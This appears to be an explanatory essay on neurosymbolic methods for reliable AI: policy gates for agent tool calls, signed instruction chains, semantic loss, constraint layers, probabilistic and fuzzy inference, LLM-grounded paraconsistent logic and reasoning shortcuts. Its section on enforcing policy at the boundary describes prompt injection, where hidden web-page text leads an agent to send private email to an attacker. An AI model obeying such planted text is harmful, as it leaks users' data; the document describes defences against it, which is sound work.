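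A better interface makes the unit part of the data. The parameter could be called `amount_cents`, or the model could send both a value and a unit, so that ordinary code can detect a missing unit or convert dollars into cents. The model can still write the wrong unit, but it no longer has to infer which one the tool requires. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe an engineering system from their company, MSBAI, whose rules engine checks records that include types and units.

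### Checking the balance

Now suppose the units are right. At 10:00 the model looks up the balance and gets $120. At 10:05 a direct debit takes $50, leaving $70. At 10:10 the user asks the agent to send $100. The $120 balance in the conversation would cover the transfer, but the current balance in the database is too low.

By Wooldridge's definition, the model does not know at 10:10 that the account holds enough money, because its conversation would be the same with or without the direct debit. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* proves a related result about guards, programs that accept or refuse actions. A sound guard accepts an action only if every possible world that matches its observations permits it. If the account might have been emptied since 10:00, a sound guard that reads only the conversation must refuse every transfer. A guard that reads the current balance can accept exactly the transfers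 that the account can cover.

In the paper's example, an assistant checks a passport application and records it as ready, and then the applicant edits a field. The record stays in the conversation, but it is evidence only about the earlier draft. Memory can also go wrong when nothing outside has changed. Agents often summarise long conversations to save space, and a summary may alter a figure or drop a qualification. The paper therefore treats such a summary as a new message that needs its own check.

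Even a fresh reading of the balance can go out of date before the transfer happens. If the account holds $120 and two requests for $100 arrive together, both may pass the check before either reduces the balance. Banks avoid this with a database transaction, which performs the check and the debit as one indivisible step. The check therefore works best in the system that stores the balance.

### Enforcing a policy at the boundary

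The same principle applies to every tool an agent can use. A symbolic gate holds the passwords and keys needed to run the tools, and the model can only propose calls. For each proposed call c, the gate reads the current state s and runs the call only if a policy P(c, s) permits it. Every call that runs therefore satisfies P, even if an attacker has taken control of the model.

This guarantee holds only if the model has no other route to the tools, such as a command line with the same passwords. The gate must read the state correctly, and the state must not change before the call runs. The policy must also cover everything its writers want to forbid. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* proves a general version of this guarantee, which also requires the system's records to match what its components returned.

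Some policies depend on earlier calls. Suppose an agent reads a private email, then opens a web page, then sends a message. Each step may be harmless alone, but hidden text on the page could instruct the model to send the email's contents to an attacker. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". To block it, the gate has to record what the agent has read and refuse outgoing messages once that includes both private data and untrusted content.

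Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, enforce a fixed order of steps with digital signatures. Their system works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a member of staff signs the beginning of a list of instructions. Each instruction contains a short digital fingerprint of the next, so any later change or reordering becomes detectable.
2. A symbolic controller verifies the signature and releases one instruction at a time.
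3. The model proposes a tool call for that instruction.
4. A verifier compares the call's arguments with the constraints in the instruction. The call runs only if they match, and the system logs the result.

Weng and colleagues aim to ensure that a hijacked model cannot run anything outside the signed instructions. They do not try to prevent the hijacking itself, and their security argument depends on signatures being hard to forge. The protection also depends on how tightly the instructions are constrained. If a signed instruction allows a payment to any recipient, an attacker can still choose the recipient.

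They rejected a neural judge because its verdicts would be probabilistic, and an optional checking tool because the agent could skip it. Both reasons also apply to proof checking.

They tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read, and on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. They also tested it against their own set of attacks on tool arguments and against attacks designed to adapt to the defence. Attack success fell to near zero, with what they call "acceptable utility" on legitimate tasks.

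Much of that protection comes from deciding the steps in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose freely among tools while they work. Their design suits jobs such as preparing a financial report, where staff know the sequence of actions but the agent has to interpret unstructured documents.

### Permitted calls that are still wrong

A policy gate blocks forbidden calls, but most wrong calls are permitted. An agent may send a payment today when the user wanted to schedule it for Friday, or pay the wrong one of two contacts called Ana. It may also read "pending" in the tool's reply and report that the payment has arrived. A policy that permits ordinary payments permits the first two calls, and the third mistake happens after the gate has checked the call.

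Chiatti and colleagues note that an agent's reliability depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and they describe both as "often brittle". An early mistake can also spread through a long task. If the agent looks up the account number of the wrong person named Ana, every later payment to that account will be well formed and consistent with the first.

GURU's results give some idea of the errors that remain when symbolic checks are in place. One application of the system is setting up simulations of the airflow around aircraft. For aircraft shapes new to it, the system raised the share of simulations that settled on a stable solution from under 1% to 74%, with one attempt at each of 100 cases. Grosvenor and colleagues credit the symbolic layer with a 13-point improvement in how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface,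 so the checks improved the quality of the work as well as blocking bad actions. About a quarter of the simulations still did not reach a stable solution.

In another test, the system operated ParaView, a program for visualising scientific data. Its success rate rose from 55% to 75% after the developers added a searchable graph of knowledge about the software and adapted the models to particular roles. The gain came from better information and training rather than stricter enforcement. Neither figure shows how many failures were caused by wrong tools or wrong arguments.

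Agents can correct some of these mistakes themselves. MCP recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can try again. In the specification's example, a tool rejects a departure date in the past and supplies today's date, so the model can choose a valid one. The $1 transfer to Ana produces no error message, so the agent has no reason to try again.

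## Logical constraints and inference over neural outputs

A policy gate receives one definite call and either runs it or refuses it. A network that reads a camera image usually outputs probabilities, so a logical rule applied to its output has to handle values such as 0.9 rather than just true or false.

Suppose a camera watches the lift door. The network has one output for "open", which gives 0.9, and another for "closed", which gives 0.2. Exactly one of the two should be true, but nothing makes the network respect this. Treating the outputs as independent, which is a modelling choice, gives these probabilities:

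| Open | Closed | Probability | After conditioning on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.973 |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.027 |
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |

The rule holds with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The other 0.26 is on doors that are both open and closed, or neither.

### Penalising violations

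Developers can use the 0.74 as a training signal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined a penalty that shrinks as the rule becomes more probable. For a rule α and outputs p₁ to pₙ, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor:

L(α, p) = −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} ( ∏_{xᵢ = 1} pᵢ × ∏_{xᵢ = 0} (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum runs over every assignment x that satisfies α. Each term is the probability of one assignment, which is the product of pᵢ for each statement that is true in x and 1 − pᵢ for each that is false. For the door, the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. It would be 0 if the outputs were exactly 1 and 0. Developers multiply the semantic loss by a chosen weight and add it to the network's ordinary loss.

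Calculating this penalty does not require knowing whether the door was really open, so it also works on unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%.

However, the penalty pushes the network towards whichever valid answer it already favours. In the door example, the loss falls if the probability of "open" rises or that of "closed" falls. If the door is actually closed, training on this image will make the network more confident in the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to how well the underlying network performs.

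They also trained a network to find the shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing. Without the penalty, only 7% of its outputs on test grids were valid paths between the right points. With the penalty, 70% were valid, but only 28.5% matched the correct path. Three in ten outputs still broke the rule because a penalty encourages compliance but doesn't guarantee it.

### Enforcing the rule in the output layer

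A constraint layer applies the rule every time the network runs. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, compute the probability of an output y for an input x as:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's distribution, and c is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Z is the total probability that q gives to valid outputs, which is 0.74 for the door. The layer raises the probability of "open" from 0.72 to 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973 and that of "closed" from 0.02 to 0.027. This conditions q on the rule exactly, whereas masking one token at a time only approximates that conditioning.

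Every output that breaks the rule now has probability zero. The guarantee holds for any input and any network, as long as the network gives nonzero probability to at least one valid output. Otherwise Z is 0 and the formula is undefined.

A valid output can still be wrong, because c checks only whether the output satisfies the rule. If the network has misread a closed door, the layer returns "open" with a probability of 97.3% without breaking the rule. Conditioning can also hide warning signs. Suppose a coat covers the lens and the network's outputs fall to 0.01 for "open" and 0.0003 for "closed". Almost all of the probability is then on "neither", but conditioning discards it and again returns "open" with a probability of about 97%. Engineers can keep the warning by recording Z, which has dropped from 0.74 to about 0.01.

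The rule itself may also be wrong. If it requires a door to be either open or closed, the layer can't output the correct state for a door jammed halfway. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can worsen a network's results.

### Faster layers with narrower guarantees

Calculating Z can take too long when a network has many outputs. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that avoids this calculation by assigning values to variables one at a time. Before the network runs, a compiler derives extra rules from the original ones so that each choice leaves at least one permitted value for the next variable. At each step, the layer selects the permitted value to which the network gives the highest probability, then adjusts the probabilities so that this value ranks first.

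For example, suppose an object must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, CASPER changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Yellow is now the most probable colour, so choosing the top value obeys the rule, but sampling from the new probabilities breaks it almost 60% of the time. With the layer designed by Ahmed and colleagues, sampling also obeys the rule.

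Settling variables in order can also miss the best valid answer. Suppose two medicines must never be combined, and a network recommends A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9. If the layer settles A first, it selects A and must then reject B. Under the network's probabilities, A alone has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, compared with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B alone. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) similarly notes that different orders produce different versions of CCN+, an earlier layer that also corrects outputs in sequence.

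In return, CASPER can handle much larger problems. On 30 × 30 maps from the game Warcraft, exact methods timed out and approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, while CASPER's paths were always valid. On Sudoku, CASPER got 66% of boards completely right. A grid can obey every rule and still be the wrong solution, for example because it changes one of the clues.

Other layers enforce limits on physical quantities. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) combines numerical limits with logical conditions and guarantees that the output meets them exactly, as long as some output can. Its experiments showed a trade-off between constraint tightness and network accuracy. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle constraints with curved boundaries by correcting the output repeatedly, using a straight-line approximation each time. They prove that under certain regularity conditions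 the remaining violation can be made as small as the user likes. A controller with a hard limit of 100 degrees would therefore need a slightly lower limit in the layer to allow for that violation.

### Reasoning from neural probabilities

The rules so far restrict what a network may output, but rules can also derive conclusions that no network predicts directly. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for this purpose. A DeepProbLog program contains logical rules and basic facts with probabilities, and neural networks supply some of those probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that semantic loss handles only propositional logic, whereas DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables, so one rule for addition covers every pair of images.

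*Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2024) gives the formula for the probability of an answer a:

P(a) = Σ_{F entails a} ( ∏_{f in F} p_f × ∏_{f not in F} (1 − p_f) )

F is a set of basic facts that might be true together, and the sum includes every F that, combined with the rules, entails the answer a. Semantic loss uses the same weighted sum, but includes the cases where the rule holds instead of those where the answer follows.

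The standard test is to add handwritten digits. Suppose a network gives the first image a 0.7 chance of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 4, and the second a 0.6 chance of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 4. Two pairs of digits add up to 8:

- 3 + 5 has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- 4 + 4 has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

The probability that the sum is 8 is therefore 0.54. The same method gives 0.28 for 7 and 0.18 for 9. Developers can train the network using only the correct sum, 8, as the label, because the formula shows how each digit's probability affects the result. The label is the same whether the digits were 3 and 5 or 4 and 4, and this ambiguity is one source of reasoning shortcuts.

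The 0.54 is exact given the input probabilities, but inference does not check whether those probabilities are well calibrated. A network is well calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Small calibration errors can compound when a conclusion depends on many facts. Suppose it needs ten independent facts and the network gives each a probability of 0.99. Exact inference returns 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If facts with that score are true only 95% of the time, the correct figure is about 60%.

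*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can reason exactly and still make many errors. Its system used exact inference to add pairs of four-digit numbers and got 83% of the sums right. The arithmetic was perfect, so the errors came from misreading the eight digits. If those misreadings were independent, a network that read about 97.7% of single digits correctly would produce this result.

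### The cost of exact inference

A set of n true-or-false facts has 2ⁿ possible assignments. Checking one may be quick, as with a single addition, but summing over all the assignments that give the right answer is not. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

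Many systems reduce the work by compiling the rules into a circuit, which replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. For the door, the circuit for "(open and not closed) or (closed and not open)" calculates 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

This replacement is correct only if the circuit has a suitable form. Translating "open or closed" directly gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a probability, because the sum counts the case where both are true twice. The compiler has to rewrite the formula so that the alternatives can't be true together. "Open, or closed and not open" gives the correct 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92. Statements joined by "and" must also share no variables, or multiplying their probabilities may give the wrong result.

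A compiled circuit can be reused for every image because only the numbers change, and each calculation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. However, that size can grow exponentially with the rules. Marra and colleagues note that graphics processors speed up the calculation but do not prevent this growth.

Valentin and colleagues' system, DPNL, avoids building the whole circuit by assigning values one at a time and using a symbolic procedure, called an oracle, to check whether the answer is already settled. When checking whether 81 images of digits form a valid Sudoku grid, for example, the oracle can reject every grid that has a 5 in two particular cells of the same row, without considering the other 79 cells. If the oracle can't decide, DPNL assigns another value. Valentin and colleagues prove that the result is exact if the oracle's definite answers are always correct and it can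 decide every complete assignment. An oracle that often returns "undecided" slows the search but doesn't make the result wrong.

A variant, ApproxDPNL, can stop early and still return certified bounds on the exact probability. Suppose it has shown that assignments with a total probability of 0.5 give the answer and that assignments with a total of 0.3 do not. The remaining 0.2 is unresolved, so the exact probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the midpoint, 0.6, is wrong by at most 0.1. If an action requires a probability of at least 0.4, the system can stop searching at this point because the lower bound already meets that threshold. The interval always contains the exact probability, but after a short search it may be too wide to be useful.

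Other approximations give weaker guarantees. Scallop, another neurosymbolic language, can keep only the k most probable proofs of an answer. With k = 1, it would keep only 3 + 5 and return a probability of 0.42 for a sum of 8 instead of 0.54. Choosing k limits the computation but not the error, which depends on how much probability the discarded proofs had. A-NeSI trains a network to predict the result of the inference, so both the inputs and the calculation come from learned components.

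Training requires gradients, which measure how the result changes when a network's outputs change. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that no polynomial-time method can approximate these gradients with probabilistic guarantees in general, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. It also proposes WeightME, an estimator with such guarantees under mild assumptions. WeightME samples satisfying assignments in proportion to their probability, which can itself be slow.

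| Method | How it saves work | What it guarantees about the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled circuit | Uses one circuit for every input | Exact result |
| DPNL | Settles many assignments at once | Exact result |
| ApproxDPNL | Stops the search early | An interval that contains the exact result |
| WeightME | Samples satisfying assignments | A gradient that is probably close to the exact one |
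| Scallop with top-k proofs | Ignores less probable proofs | No fixed limit on the error |
| A-NeSI | Predicts the result with a network | No bounds |

In the tests on adding four-digit numbers, exact DPNL needed 6.1 seconds of reasoning per training example and ApproxDPNL needed 0.27 seconds, with almost the same accuracy. DeepProbLog had already run out of time on three-digit numbers. A-NeSI took between 0.02 and 0.04 seconds but got at most 66% of sums right. This comparison understates what A-NeSI can do, because its developers reported 92.6% after much longer training. With eight-digit numbers, exact DPNL also ran out of time, and ApproxDPNL averaged 72% accuracy, close to A-NeSI's 70%.

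Good approximate training can be enough for accuracy, even without bounds. Marra and colleagues suggest using approximations that need little compute for training and saving compute-intensive certification for when the system runs.

### The laws that fuzzy logic loses

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum over assignments. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and combines the degrees one connective at a time. This is fast and usually provides gradients for training, so many systems use it to turn rules into penalties. When every degree is exactly 0 or 1, the results agree with classical logic. At intermediate degrees, some classical laws fail, and which ones fail depends on how the connectives are defined.

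The table compares three common sets of rules with exact probability. All three define "not a" as 1 − a. The middle rows use a = 0.8, and the last two use the earlier door example, with 0.9 for "open" and 0.2 for "closed".

| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a × b | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | Sum over assignments |
| a or b | a + b − a × b | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) | Sum over assignments |
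| "a and a" | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "a or not a" | 0.84 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| "a and not a" | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "(open or closed) and not (open and closed)" | 0.754 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| "(open and not closed) or (closed and not open)" | 0.726 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 |

In classical logic, "a and a" means the same as "a", and "a or not a" is always true. The product rules break both laws because they treat each appearance of a as an independent fact. Repeating a premise therefore lowers its score, and "a or not a" scores only 0.84 when a scores 0.8.

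The Gödel rules keep "a and a" equal to a but give "a or not a" only 0.8. The Łukasiewicz rules give "a or not a" the value 1 but do not always keep "a and a" equal to a. No standard fuzzy logic with this definition of "not" can keep both laws, because the minimum is the only standard rule for "and" under which "a and a" always equals a.

The formulas in the last two rows both say that exactly one of the two statements is true, but the Łukasiewicz rules give 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. Two engineers could therefore write the same requirement in different ways and train their networks with different penalties. Semantic loss gives equivalent formulas the same value. When Xu and colleagues tried to build a fuzzy penalty for their digit classifier, one wording was always fully satisfied and another was within 0.01 of full satisfaction, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn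 from.

Under the Łukasiewicz rules, an "or" statement can also be fully true when each of its parts is only partly true. In De Smet and De Raedt's mathematics department example, happiness requires coffee or a publication. If happiness is fully true and the other two are each 0.5, "coffee or a publication" has a value of min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the rule is completely satisfied. If the two values were independent probabilities instead, there would be a 25% chance of neither. A network trained with the fuzzy penalty could stop at 0.5 for both, and a program that rounded both values down would then break the rule.

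Fuzzy values can be useful for training, where only the direction of improvement matters. But they are a poor basis for a guarantee, because a value of 1 does not ensure that the final yes-or-no output obeys the rule.

### A language model as a source of truth values

Probabilistic and fuzzy systems usually rely on networks trained for a few specific facts. A language model can judge almost any statement, but its judgements may contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. For example, if "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is not addictive" are both taken as true, the first implies "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese". Together with the second, this implies that the moon is made of cheese.

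A paraconsistent logic blocks at least one of these steps, so a contradiction doesn't make everything provable. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, an extended version of their 2025 conference paper, use such a logic with a language model as the source of truth values. When the reasoner needs to know whether a basic statement is true, it asks the model two separate questions: can you verify it, and can you refute it? The two answers give four main outcomes:

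| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | A "glut", or conflicting evidence |
| No | No | A "gap", or not enough evidence |

The system submits each question several times and takes the majority answer. It stores the result so that a statement keeps the same value throughout the reasoning. A separate value covers malformed replies and failed requests, but it never occurred in the main experiments.

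The logic is a version of Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, for which earlier work had already supplied a sound and complete proof procedure. Allen and colleagues prove that both properties survive when a language model supplies the truth values. Write Γ for a set of premises and φ for a conclusion:

- Soundness: if the procedure derives φ from Γ, then φ follows from Γ whatever truth values the model assigns to the basic statements.
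- Completeness: if φ follows from Γ under every possible assignment of this kind, the procedure can derive it.

The system stores one value for each basic statement, so the model's answers form an ordinary interpretation of the logic, and the existing soundness theorem covers every such interpretation. Conversely, a store filled with suitable values can reproduce any ordinary interpretation.

This argument doesn't depend on the answers coming from a language model. It would work equally well for coin tosses, as long as the system stored each result. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the model's judgements are true. Allen and colleagues call them "metalogical" and say they concern how the reasoner treats the values, not how good the values are. The theorems also assume that the text sent to the model means the same as the formula.

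The working program goes beyond the theorems by adding the model's answers as new statements during a derivation. Its conclusions then follow from the user's premises together with those answers, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong conclusion even though every step is valid.

### What the experiments found

Allen and colleagues first measured the accuracy of the judgements on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the two-question method with simply asking whether each answer was true. They scored accuracy using macro F1, which averages performance on the true and false cases and has a maximum of 1.

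On GPQA, the three larger models scored 0.699 with two questions and 0.633 with one. On SimpleQA, they scored 0.736 and 0.657. The two-question method gave a definite verdict in only about 59% of cases and was scored only on those, while the single question always produced a verdict. The improvement therefore shows that gluts and gaps tend to mark harder cases, but not that the method chooses what to skip better than other ways of abstaining. The two-question method also used about twice as many tokens.

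The models often contradicted themselves, producing gluts in about 30% of all results. In one set of tests on SimpleQA, the GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced 20% gluts and 30% gaps. All of these models are well over a year old, so the rates for current ones may be quite different.

A second experiment tested whether the logic kept the contradictions from spreading. The researchers wrote 200 facts and 28 rules about medicines, deliberately making some of the rules false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The reasoner derived 712 more statements from these 228, including that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o then judged each derived statement.

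The system found 92 gluts, including those for all 25 opioids that the rules had classified as non-addictive and for 11 beta-blockers classified as safe for people with asthma. In each case the system kept both the false conclusion and the model's refutation, and the contradiction did not affect correct conclusions such as "ibuprofen is a painkiller". The run took about 13 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. Deriving the 712 statements took six milliseconds.

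The planted errors contradicted well-known medical facts, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would miss errors about subtle or recent facts. The experiment also depended on readable names, because the program sends formulas such as `Nonaddictive(valium)` to the model unchanged. This works for Valium but would produce a gap for a drug listed only as `compound7`.

The logic limits the effect of errors only when the model's outputs show conflict or doubt. If a model verifies a false statement and fails to refute it, the result is an ordinary "true", and no glut appears unless another statement contradicts it. Allen and colleagues accept that such errors lead to false conclusions, as a wrong fact in any database would. The theorems require the answer to be stored, so the reasoner will keep using it until someone clears it.

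## Learned concepts that satisfy the rules with the wrong meaning

A concept extractor that learns its symbols from scratch can give a symbol the wrong meaning. This is a more basic mistake than a language model makes when it misjudges a statement, because the language model learned the statement's words from ordinary text. Developers usually train extractors only on final answers, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. The rules connect the symbols to the answers, and the network can use any meanings that produce the right answers. If it learns the wrong meanings, it has learned a reasoning shortcut.

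The standard example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine training the car's concept extractor on camera images labeled only "stop" or "go". An extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light still gets every label right.

The error does harm when someone reuses the extractor. Suppose an emergency vehicle may pass a red light unless a pedestrian is present. If a person is on the road and the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian", the vehicle drives on.

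### Counting the maps that fit

Write g for the true concepts in an image, α(g) for the concepts that the extractor reports, and β for the rules that turn concepts into a label. The extractor fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

The intended α, which leaves every g unchanged, meets this condition, and any other α that meets it is a shortcut. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines an image's feasible set as the concept assignments that fit its label, and points out that training on labels cannot identify the true assignment in that set.

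In the driving example, g has four possible values: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. Only "neither" means go, so α must leave it unchanged. The other three all mean stop, so α can send each of them to any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is intended. The other 26 fit the labels even if the training images cover all four combinations and every label is correct, so more images of the same kind would not rule them out.

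Under the emergency rule, the 27 maps behave differently:

| Behaviour of the emergency vehicle | Number of maps |
|---|---|
| Drives at a pedestrian in at least one case | 15 |
| Never drives at a pedestrian, but stops when there is only a red light | 8 |
| Correct in every case | 4 |

A map is dangerous if it turns "pedestrian only" or "both" into "red light only". In a safe map, "pedestrian only" and "both" can each become either of those two combinations, and "red light only" can become any of the three. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 safe maps and leaves 15 dangerous ones. Three of the four maps that are always correct are shortcuts that confuse "pedestrian only" with "both", a difference that doesn't affect either rule.

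Now suppose one network receives only the part of the image with the traffic light, and another receives only the road. Each network can output its concept correctly, reverse it, always output yes or always output no, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. When neither concept is present, both networks must output no. When only a pedestrian is present, the light network receives the same input as before and again outputs no, so the road network must output yes. By the same argument, the light network must output yes when only a red light is present. This leaves only the intended map, but someone has to divide the image correctly first.

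A shortcut does not break the guarantees of a constraint layer or of exact inference. In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) stress that an affected system can be just as accurate on its original task and that its outputs still comply with the rules. A developer who needs only those outputs can ignore the shortcut, but it matters to anyone who relies on the symbols themselves. If the car's network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the car's explanation for stopping would cite a red light that is not there, and a proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true would not cover that pedestrian.

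### Four causes

The survey traces shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training loss and the range of functions the network can learn. A small version of digit addition shows the effect of each. The training data consist of images of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and a single network reads each digit separately.

The network can read the 4 and the 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, and the 3 and the 2 as any two that add up to 5, which gives six. In total, 60 readings fit the data, including one in which 4 means 3, 5 means 6, 3 means 1 and 2 means 4. The table shows how many remain after each change to the original task.

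| Change | Cause it addresses | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 |
| Forbid two digits from having the same meaning | Loss | 36 |
| Also ask whether the first number is larger | Rules | 15 |
| Also ask for the product | Rules | 4 |
| Add the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | Data | 1 |

Asking for both the sum and the product does not rule out every unintended reading, although the survey claims it does. Neither operation depends on the order of the numbers, so the network can still swap the meanings of 4 and 5, or of 3 and 2. The two extra sums work better because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and the other digits follow from it.

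These extra sums help only because the network processes each digit separately. If it took both digits as input at once, it could output any pair with the right total. There are ten such pairs for 9, six for 5, nine for 10 and nine for 8, so 4,860 maps would fit the four sums.

An extractor can also split probability between different sets of concepts. In the driving example, it might give "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 50% each, and the car would still stop every time. According to the survey, all such mixed shortcuts in probabilistic logic are combinations of the definite maps counted above, if the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. Eliminating every definite shortcut therefore eliminates the mixed ones too. Some forms of fuzzy logic do not have this property.

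### What label accuracy can and cannot guarantee

For most tasks, an extractor with few label errors is not guaranteed to have few concept errors, according to a 2024 result by Yang and colleagues that the survey presents. The result depends on how many concept combinations each label excludes on average. In the driving example, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one. If half of the images are labeled "stop", the average is 2, below the maximum of 3.

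Whenever the average is below the maximum and the network can learn any function, some extractor has zero loss on the labels and unlimited loss on the concepts, so zero label loss alone does not limit concept errors. A single case can make the concept loss infinite, if the extractor gives the true concepts a probability of zero. The theorem does not predict that training will find such an extractor.

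The average reaches its maximum only if each label fits exactly one combination of concept values. For two yes-or-no concepts, the rule "twice the first plus the second" has this property, because it gives each of the four combinations a different label (0, 1, 2 or 3). Few practical rules have it, since a label like "stop" is useful partly because it covers several situations.

Restricting the network makes a positive result possible. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023, as the survey explains, that labels can be enough if a single network reads each of k inputs separately and the rules pass the following test for any two different values c and c′:

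β(c, c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, c′, …, c′)

Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. The "exclusive or" of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, fails because the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would still get all the labels right. The rule passes with three bits if the label is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even, since 0, 0, 0 gives 0 and 1, 1, 1 gives 1.

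If the rules pass the test, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error as the label error approaches zero. For sums of two digits, k is 2, so reducing this bound tenfold requires a hundredfold reduction in label error. The argument relies on examples in which a value repeats. Neither 4 + 5 nor 3 + 2 repeats a digit, so 60 readings of the digits can fit both sums even though addition passes the test.

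### Checking a task for shortcuts before training

Since shortcuts depend largely on the rules and data, engineers can look for them before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search as a constraint satisfaction problem. The unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs, and the constraints are the rules applied to the training examples. A solver first confirms that the intended meanings satisfy the constraints, then searches for any others that do. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts.

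In one of the paper's examples, the outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the data include the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. If each output must have a different meaning, eight assignments are valid. Labelling the image of 0 leaves two of them, and also labelling the image of 1 leaves only the intended one. The paper's repair algorithm similarly finds a shortcut, adds a label that excludes it and repeats, so it needs at most as many rounds as there are shortcuts.

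A simple preliminary test is to swap two meanings and check whether all the constraints still hold. If they do, the task has a shortcut. A task can also have a shortcut when every swap breaks a constraint, as Takemura and colleagues show with a three-hour clock on which each output must be one hour after the previous one. Swapping any two hours breaks this rule, but moving every output forward by an hour still satisfies it.

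The paper's main analysis assumes that different outputs have different meanings, and the result can depend on this. In another example, the digits are 0 to 4 and the sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Under the assumption, only the intended meanings fit. Without it, a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Training on sums does not stop a network from giving two digits the same meaning, so a certificate that relies on the assumption would be misleading. The solver can also search without the assumption, which is safer unless something else ensures that the meanings differ.

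Checking a task for shortcuts can be slow, because deciding whether it has none is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like exact probabilistic inference in general. The survey describes a tool, countrss, that estimates the number instead, but the tool assumes the network extracts concepts separately.

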